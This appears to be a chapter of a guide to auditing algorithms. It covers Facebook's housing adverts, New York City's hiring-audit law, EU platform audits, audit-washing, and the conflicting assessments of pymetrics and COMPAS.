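The successful audits tended to name a specific system and make specific demands, so the system's owner could not easily deny responsibility. Besides measuring, the auditors looked for harms together with affected people, explained the results to the public and worked with campaigners, lawyers or regulators who could apply pressure. The timing of the audit and the type of organisation that did it mattered less. Among academic audits of products and models, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability".

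The comparison is unfair to academics in some respects. It sets two of the best-known investigative newsrooms against hundreds of ordinary conference papers. The academic sample also omits journals such as *Science*, which published the audit of the health-care risk score that New York's regulators acted on. Changes can also come years after a paper, with no record of what prompted them. It is still sensible to be specific and to plan for what happens after publication, but this evidence can't show how much either would improve an audit's chances of leading to change.

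### Facebook's housing adverts

In October 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought an advert in Facebook's housing category and told Facebook not to show it to Black, Asian-American or Hispanic users. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although US law forbids discriminatory housing adverts. In February 2017 the company promised automatic checks. ProPublica tried again that November with dozens of rental adverts that excluded groups such as Black people and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved every one.

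Tech Policy Press' *Facebook settles lawsuit stemming from HUD discrimination complaint* lists problematic categories besides race, including "service animal" and "Hijab Fashion". Advertisers could also limit an audience to people whom Facebook had classified as "Christian" or "Childfree". In 2019 Facebook settled with civil-rights groups and agreed to stop housing advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. By then, researchers had shown that Facebook's delivery algorithm could skew an advert's audience even if the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

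The federal case began with a complaint that a HUD official filed in 2018, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department announces settlement with Meta* (2022). The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement together in June 2022. The lawsuit was the department's first over algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022).

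The penalty of about $115,000 was the highest the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta, Facebook's owner, earned about that much in revenue every half minute. The changes to the product mattered more. Meta had to stop using a tool that found people similar to those an advertiser had already chosen, and the Justice Department gave it until December 2022 to build a system that would reduce disparities in ad delivery.

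The new system compares the people eligible to see an advert with those who saw it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and receive 42% of the views, the gap is 8 percentage points. The consultancy Guidehouse, which the Justice Department and Meta selected together, checked Meta's regular reports against agreed targets. In one review, Guidehouse found that, under one of the measures, the gap by estimated race or ethnicity was at most 10 points for 81.3% of the adverts and at most 5 points for 58.8%.

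Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. That is good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly, but the data came from Meta. Guidehouse did not have detailed records for the period and supplemented its analysis with a synthetic dataset. The agreed measures also left out adverts with fewer than 300 views. Meta could narrow the gap between Black and white users by showing fewer housing adverts to white users, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that more Black users see them.

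Guidehouse later verified that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit. The court's supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Without that supervision, outsiders must rely mainly on paired adverts to check whether the system still works.

It took lawsuits by civil-rights groups and the government to force these changes. ProPublica's second round of adverts was still important because it showed that Facebook's promised checks had failed.

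### Repeating an audit

Repeating an audit is most useful when the owner announces a repair or replaces the model. The auditor can also set a date for the repeat in the original report, which gives the owner a deadline. The repeat should cover the version in use at the time. If the old version is still available, it helps to test both in the same week so that a change in test conditions can't explain a difference between them.

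An auditor who retests a system should repeat the whole set of cases, not only those that failed. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of answering any question wrongly. In a test of 500 questions, it will get about 100 wrong. If the auditor asks only those 100 again, the chatbot will get about 80 of them right, although nobody has repaired anything.

The auditor needs cases the owner has never seen to tell whether the owner has repaired the system or just tuned it to the test. The easiest method is to split the cases at random before the first audit, test both halves and publish only one. Suppose the system gets 30% of each half wrong in the first audit. A year later, it gets 5% of 200 published cases wrong, but 20% of 200 unpublished ones. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance, so the owner has probably tuned the system to the published cases, though it may also have made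 a smaller genuine improvement.

The auditor can then try related tasks and other groups:

| Published cases | Unpublished cases | Related tasks or groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No better | No better | The owner tuned the system to the test |
| Better | Better | No better | The owner repaired the reported fault only |
| Better | Better | Better | The owner made a broader repair or introduced a better model |

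The celebrity test by Raji and colleagues suggests that Microsoft and Amazon had fixed little beyond the reported fault. Both companies' products classified gender almost equally well for all four groups in photographs that the earlier audits had not used. But when the products estimated age, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 percentage points at each company. Some of that gap may reflect the test set, in which the lighter-skinned women were on average about five years younger than the darker-skinned women. Nobody had measured the age gap before *Gender Shades*, so it may once have been larger.

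A repeat audit should use the same interface that ordinary customers use, in case the company has fixed only the version it offers to auditors. If the fix has worked, the auditor should publish that as prominently as the original finding. Customers need to know, and a company that gets no credit for fixing one fault has less reason to fix the next.

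## Commissioning an audit, or judging one that the law requires

Companies that want to show they have repaired a system often hire an auditor themselves. They negotiate the scope and fee, supply the data and comment on a draft. They also decide whether anyone else sees the result, unless a law or the contract requires otherwise. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid unfavourable findings.

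Outsiders watch these audits because the law now requires some of them. Employers in New York City may not use certain hiring software without one, and the largest online platforms in the EU must pay for one every year. Journalists and researchers usually lack the data to repeat an audit, but they can check whether it exists, whether it followed the rules and whether its conclusions fit what they observe from outside.

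### What New York City requires of employers

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The tool's vendor has no such duty, though it may arrange an audit for its customers.

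The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

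An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them belong to the first group, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. An auditor could meet the city's minimum requirements without reporting the interview ratio.

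The department's worked example also shows how unstable the ratio is for small groups. The software selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. This is the only ratio in the example below 0.8, and selecting one more of these women would raise it to 0.90. The auditor could omit the ratio because these women make up less than 2% of the applicants. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate it.

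Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

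### What the law leaves open

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its official answers to common questions, confirms how much the employer and the auditor can decide:

| Question | The city's answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law apply? | Only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions | An employer who weighs the score and an interview equally needs no audit |
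| Which part of hiring counts? | The assessment of people who have applied, but not searches of CV databases or invitations to apply | A tool can pass people over before the audited stage |
| Whose data may the auditor use? | Several employers' records, even for different types of job, if this employer contributed its own or has never used the tool | One employer's disparity disappears in the total |
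| What if there are too few records? | The auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standard | The test cases don't resemble the real applicants |
| What must follow a bad result? | This law requires no action, though discrimination law still applies | The employer publishes the figures and keeps using the tool |

In another of the city's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with those figures could comply with Local Law 144 simply by publishing them.

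The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. Being paid for the audit doesn't disqualify an auditor, and neither does hoping to be hired again the next year.

### How many employers published an audit

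For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Many could have decided that the law didn't cover them, which is what 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers said. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

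The published results were also remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the New York law, some of whom said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

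Selective publication would explain this pattern, although a few interviews cannot show how common it is. Employers have a motive for it, because a low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could far exceed the fines for posting nothing. Pooled data could also have raised some ratios.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

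Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm sells such audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The city declined to investigate all 17 fully, and outsiders can't tell how many were real violations. The 32 companies had all published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted none.

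The city had relied on complaints and received only two about these tools. So few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that software scored them, and complaining was difficult. In a test by state auditors, 75% of calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its then-commissioner had already told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and consult technical experts, but not to look systematically for unreported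 violations or study why complaints were so rare.

The department has since gained more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The office would receive complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose fines. A stronger agency can catch employers who post defective audits, but it would need to inspect how employers use their software to catch those who wrongly exempt themselves.

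Connecticut chose to require notices instead of audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants which tool they use, for what purpose and with what data, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). In discrimination cases, courts may consider evidence of testing for bias. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but not to publish bad results.

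### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the same platforms and search engines that must give researchers access to data under Article 40. The audits cover each company's duties under the Act, from handling users' complaints to reducing systemic risks.

The EU's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than New York's. A firm cannot audit a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must not sell the platform such services for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

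The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative, and adds recommendations unless the opinion is fully positive. The platform has a month to set out how it will follow them or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential information.

Because the reports are public, outsiders can compare how different auditors assess compliance with the same duty. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares them on the rule that platforms must let users label their own posts as advertising. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines selected reports on three other duties: the ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling, the ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data, and the duty to explain how recommendations work. It found that methods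 differed considerably and that the assessments of AI systems lacked technical depth.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, much like the sock-puppet audits researchers already run. To check the ban on profiling minors, for instance, an auditor could open 40 accounts with a stated age of 15. Half would watch football videos and half make-up videos, with everything else the same. If the football accounts saw more adverts for sports shoes, the platform would probably be using their viewing history. The auditor should also count paid posts by influencers, which a test limited to formal adverts would miss.

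The auditors have a reasonable defence. Many of the Act's duties concern procedures, such as answering complaints, and documents, interviews and samples of past cases are the right evidence for those. Simulated users also cannot show how a platform uses data internally. Two groups of test accounts might see the same adverts even though the platform had stored sensitive information about them, and an auditor could find that information in code or logs. The Act also gives auditors few numerical thresholds, so some differences in method are to be expected. Auditors are starting to compare their work, as KPMG (2026) does in a benchmark of the 2024 reports.

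This defence doesn't justify relying on a platform's description of its algorithm when the auditor could test it. The EU's detailed rules for these audits already allow experiments on algorithmic systems. Combining the platform's description with test results would be better.

The EU AI Act mostly relies on companies to assess themselves. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the maker must document the system's risks, data and testing, and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. An outside body checks only certain systems, including some biometric ones. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

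### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an audit to look accountable without being held to account. Even with accurate figures and an honest auditor, a company can commission a narrow test, pass it and then advertise the whole product as "independently audited". Critics accused HireVue of something similar when it publicised ORCAA's report.

Under Local Law 144, an employer can truthfully announce that its software passed the city's bias audit even if the auditor never examined age or disability, used mostly other companies' data and could not have given a failing grade. Wright and colleagues found one employer that posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not apply to its tool, so it could take credit for the audit without accepting the duty to repeat it.

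Even so, a weak audit can be more useful than none if the company has to publish it. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations only because the companies had posted something to check. The best test for audit-washing is to compare the company's public claim with what the auditor measured. For example, a company is audit-washing if it cites its tool's impact ratio of 0.85 for women last year as proof that its hiring is fair, but not if it only reports the ratio.

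### Remedies from other kinds of auditing

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues looked for remedies in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields with a longer history of audits. They concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to be enough unless the institutions around them are well designed. Their proposals include accrediting auditors, changing who selects and pays them, and collecting public reports of incidents.

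Accreditation would address a gap in New York, where Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. But a licence does not remove a conflict of interest. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen was licensed when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The United States then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Comptroller's review suggests that inspection would help with algorithms too, since a second look at the same audits found many more potential problems. Accreditation should apply only to audits that the law requires, because newsrooms and campaign groups might not qualify.

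The evidence is stronger for changing who selects and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

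The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. New York could still copy the design. Employers would pay into a city fund, the city would assign an auditor to each, and a second auditor would recalculate a sample of the results from the original records. This would reduce auditors' incentive to please employers, but only where employers admit that the law covers them.

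Public incident reports could help auditors decide which systems to examine. In aviation and medicine, regulators collect reports of accidents and side effects from many places and look for patterns that no single airline or hospital would notice. Reports work less well for harms that victims cannot see, such as when software scores a rejected applicant lower than similar people. Incident reports are therefore useful alongside regular testing but would replace it poorly, as New York's two complaints suggest.

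### Questions to put to a paid audit

A paid audit's report, like any other, should state who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor had and whom the figures leave out. Paid audits also raise the questions below, which anyone commissioning one can settle in the contract. Readers can ask the company for any answers missing from the published report.

1. Who decided which systems needed an audit? Ask for a list of similar tools that the company left out, with the reasons.
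2. Did the data come from this company and this kind of decision? If the auditor pooled several employers' records, ask for this employer's figures separately.
3. Does the measure match how staff use the output? A comparison at the median is little help if only the top 10% get interviews.
4. What result would have counted as a failure, and who set that standard? An audit that nobody could fail is only a description.
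5. Had the company committed itself to publishing before it knew the result? If it has posted audits for some years and not others, ask about the gaps.
6. Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated any part of the work?
7. What did the company change afterwards, and did the auditor check the change?

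## When audits of the same system disagree

Two audits of the same system can reach different results without either auditor having made a mistake. Of the three teams that have assessed pymetrics' hiring tests, two reported favourable results and the third found racial disparities. Journalists and a software vendor drew opposite conclusions about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In both cases, most of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions.

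### Three assessments of pymetrics

People who apply for a job through pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, then trains the model to tell those staff apart from other players. The model recommends applicants who play like the staff, and employers are unlikely to consider the others.

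The company's own researchers analysed 60 jobs at 26 employers, with about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. The impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white ones averaged 0.93, and no group they studied averaged below 0.8. But the ratio varied between jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, roughly one job in ten would have been below 0.8, so the average was a poor guide to the ratio for any particular job.

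In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University, paid by pymetrics, audited the company's software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team examined the code for seven completed models, and the full data for one, to check whether pymetrics tested each model against the four-fifths rule before using it. The code ran the test correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. The auditors also tried to get a biased model through by feeding the code manipulated data, and failed. A careless employee could still have skipped the test, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made that unlikely. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed, within limits that the paper sets out.

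Before using a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, rather than on the job's applicants. The company said it later rechecked its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not examine those checks. They had also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. When they compared pairs of racial groups on each game measure, they found significant differences in between 17.5% and 33.4% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test.

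Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the results of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and could remove confidential information, but it could not veto publication. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so the overall result again passed. A New York City bias audit may pool several employers' records, so it could have ended with this overall result.

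The researchers went on to examine each position separately, and their figures are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 17.6% | Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants before correction for multiple tests (136 of the 772 with enough data) |
| 10.6% | The same after correction (82 of 772) |
| 25.87% | The share of Black applicants' applications that went to those 82 positions (39,986 applications) |
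| 30.70% | The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 |

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) wrongly gives 10.62% as a share of all the jobs in the dataset, although 974 positions had too little data to test. The headline also wrongly applies the figure of over 25% to Black applicants rather than to their applications.

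If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended. Among applications from Asian applicants, 14.74% went to positions with adverse impact against them. The share was 43.84% for Black women, one of the combined groups that the 2020 audit left out.

The study also has gaps. About 60% of applicants gave no race, whereas pymetrics had told the Northeastern team that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may arise because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The data also end in 2022, the year Harver bought pymetrics, so they don't show how its current models behave. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg.

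### How all three can be right

The teams asked different questions:

| Assessment | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics' own analysis | Do the models recommend each group at similar rates on average? | Yes |
| Northeastern University | Does the company test its models for adverse impact before using them? | Yes |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Do real applicants for each position get recommendations at similar rates? | Usually, but 82 of 772 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants |

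A model can pass a bias test before use and fail the same test afterwards. Suppose it recommends 50% of the white players in the reference group and 45% of the Black players, a ratio of 0.90. If the job then attracts white applicants who play more like the current staff, the model might recommend 60% of them and still 45% of Black applicants. The ratio would fall to 0.75, even though the model is the same and both calculations are correct.

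Sarah Bana, a co-author of the 2026 study, gives a similar account in an interview by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*. She says that the earlier analysis averaged across positions, covered far fewer of them and included some overseas, where US employment law may not apply. She suspects that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons, and someone close to poverty may have good reason to be cautious. The differences in play that the Northeastern team found fit this explanation, but Bana stresses that her study contains no causal evidence.

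The three results would conflict if they all concerned the checks pymetrics said it made on real applicants. Either those checks missed the 82 positions, or the company found problems and acted only after many people had applied. No outside team has published an audit of those checks.

A careful result can also turn into a broader claim. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the Northeastern team's longer report (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), concludes that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The models did conform in testing before use, but a buyer could easily take the conclusion to cover real applicants. In October 2025 Kun still presented the audit as an example of accountability in practice. Bana, too, had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

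### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS calculates a defendant's risk of reoffending from criminal records and the defendant's own answers. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The predictions were correct for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, but the types of error differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

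The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a score meant the same for each group, since Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica, which had published the investigation, replied that this was the view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that the scores looked very different to defendants whom the software had wrongly classified as future criminals.

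Both sides had described the score correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) showed that the unequal error rates followed from using a score that predicts equally well for two groups that reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

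The score correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone who doesn't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any score with a cut-off, however someone designed it. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, and that the base rates are 0.51 and 0.39, about the rates for Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. With 2,000 people in each group, the results are:

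| | Base rate 0.51 | Base rate 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,020 | 780 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 663 | 507 |
| Others rated high risk | 442 | 338 |
| All who don't reoffend | 980 | 1,220 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

Even if a high rating is equally reliable in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, someone who won't reoffend can be much more likely to get a high rating in the group with the higher reoffending rate. In the real data, COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

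Northpointe could have removed this gap in false positive rates only by creating another gap. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 28% and keep PPV at 0.6, the score would have to miss 60% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 35% in the other group. If the false positive and false negative rates were each the same in both groups, a high rating would be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

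*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives, neither of which is likely for predictions of crime. It also says that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a related impossibility.

### What more data could and could not settle

More court records would give more precise values for each term in the equation, but they could not make both sides' measures equal across groups while the base rates differ. They also could not show whether it is worse for a judge to read the same score differently for each group or for innocent members of one group to be misjudged more often. People have to decide that, and the answer may depend on whether a high score leads to drug treatment or a longer sentence.

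Some of the dispute was about data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its two-year dataset incorrectly and so included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changed the error rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend, so extra reoffenders hardly affect it. An auditor who heard only that ProPublica's data were wrong might have dismissed a finding that still held after the correction.

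The records also leave out people who committed crimes but weren't caught. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the true base rates could be closer together than the recorded ones. Better evidence on the true rates could reduce or even remove the conflict, but it would not show which measure should take priority if the rates still differed.

Zaccour and colleagues argue that disputes like this one result largely from auditors' poor access to data, and that better access could prevent them. That is plausible for the argument over the dataset but much less convincing for the main dispute, because an auditor with every record and the full source code would still have been constrained by the same equation.

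### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ProPublica compared error rates, and Northpointe compared what a high score meant | Report both measures and argue openly for one |
| Boundary | One team examined pymetrics' models before use, and another examined real applicants' results | Measure the same stage, for the same positions |
| Data | ProPublica's dataset included too many reoffenders | Correct the data and recalculate |
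| Version | IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women halved between the tests of 2017 and 2018 | Run the same cases on both versions |
| Interest | pymetrics and Northpointe assessed products that they sold | Have someone without a stake repeat the analysis |

Audits can disagree for several of these reasons at once. The 2020 audit of pymetrics and the 2026 study also covered different versions of the system, because the audit examined code from one summer and the study examined four years of results. Splitting the study's results by year would show whether most of the affected positions dated from before or after the audit.

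It makes sense to compare dates and versions first, because that takes minutes, and then the data and the boundary of each audit. If two auditors used the same records for the same stage of the same system and still disagree, they are probably holding it to different standards. Knowing who paid for an audit is a good reason to check the work, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it. Nobody has shown that pymetrics made calculation errors. The company chose a question with a reassuring answer, which a reader could have noticed without knowing who employed the researchers. Critics have interests too, since a newspaper or a university lab gets more attention for finding bias than for finding none.

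Auditors may agree on the measurements and still all miss a harm. Chien and colleagues describe a lawsuit, later settled, in which people in New York prisons alleged that COMPAS ignored how much they had matured and so reduced younger prisoners' chances of parole. Comparing Black and white defendants' error rates, or the meaning of their scores, would not have uncovered that problem.

### Using several methods together

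Methods are most useful together when each does something another cannot. Tests from outside can reveal a problem without anyone's permission, while records show how large it is among real people. Access to the model or its documents can help explain the cause. Affected people can say why the problem matters and whether the auditor has measured the right thing. In the case of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, lawyers first noticed whom the agency was accusing, the national statistics office measured the disparity, and the agency's simple profile showed which criteria it had used.

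Bommasani and colleagues studied whether employers' use of the same vendor leads to some applicants being rejected everywhere. In the records they examined, 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation from any of them, more than they would expect if the decisions were independent. To see whether this was normal in hiring, they compared it with an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks rather than recommendations, but it supports the view that the shared vendor made a difference.

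Records alone could not show whether the unlucky applicants would have done better elsewhere. The researchers therefore had pymetrics run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply everywhere. In a simulation of more realistic searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers did not interview applicants, who might have explained how repeated rejection affected their search or why they played the games as they did.

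Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they rely on the same source. All three assessments of pymetrics used data or code from the company, so an error in its records could have misled every team in the same way.

### When the methods conflict

Auditors who need a company's cooperation may have to publish less. *Algorithm Audits*, a page on Christo Wilson's website, distinguishes the audits he and his colleagues do without permission from those they do with willing companies. For the pymetrics audit, they published their contract and budget, took payment before delivering any findings and kept the final say over the text. They still had to cut their report's section on how pymetrics trains its models, although the later paper included a version without trade secrets.

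The 2026 researchers had more freedom to publish but could not share the data. Their agreement required them to delete it when their access ended, which was due at the end of 2025. Other researchers therefore cannot recalculate the figure of 82 positions unless the company supplies the data again. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing anything, and they suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. Until then, auditors can reduce the problem by negotiating for an independent archive to keep a secure copy.

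Keeping a test secret can conflict with the owner's right to reply. The Northeastern team did not tell pymetrics its methods or detailed questions, and did not explain why when it needed more data. This made it harder for the company to prepare, but it also kept pymetrics from pointing out any misunderstanding during the audit. Before the audit, both sides had signed a contract that gave the company 30 days to fix any problem privately before the team discussed it in public.

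Notifying the system's owner once the evidence is safe helps reconcile the two aims, but it doesn't oblige the owner to be equally open. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's results before publication, but according to ProPublica, it disclosed only the basics of its formula and withheld the calculations as proprietary. An auditor in that position should publish the objection and say which parts of it outsiders can't check.
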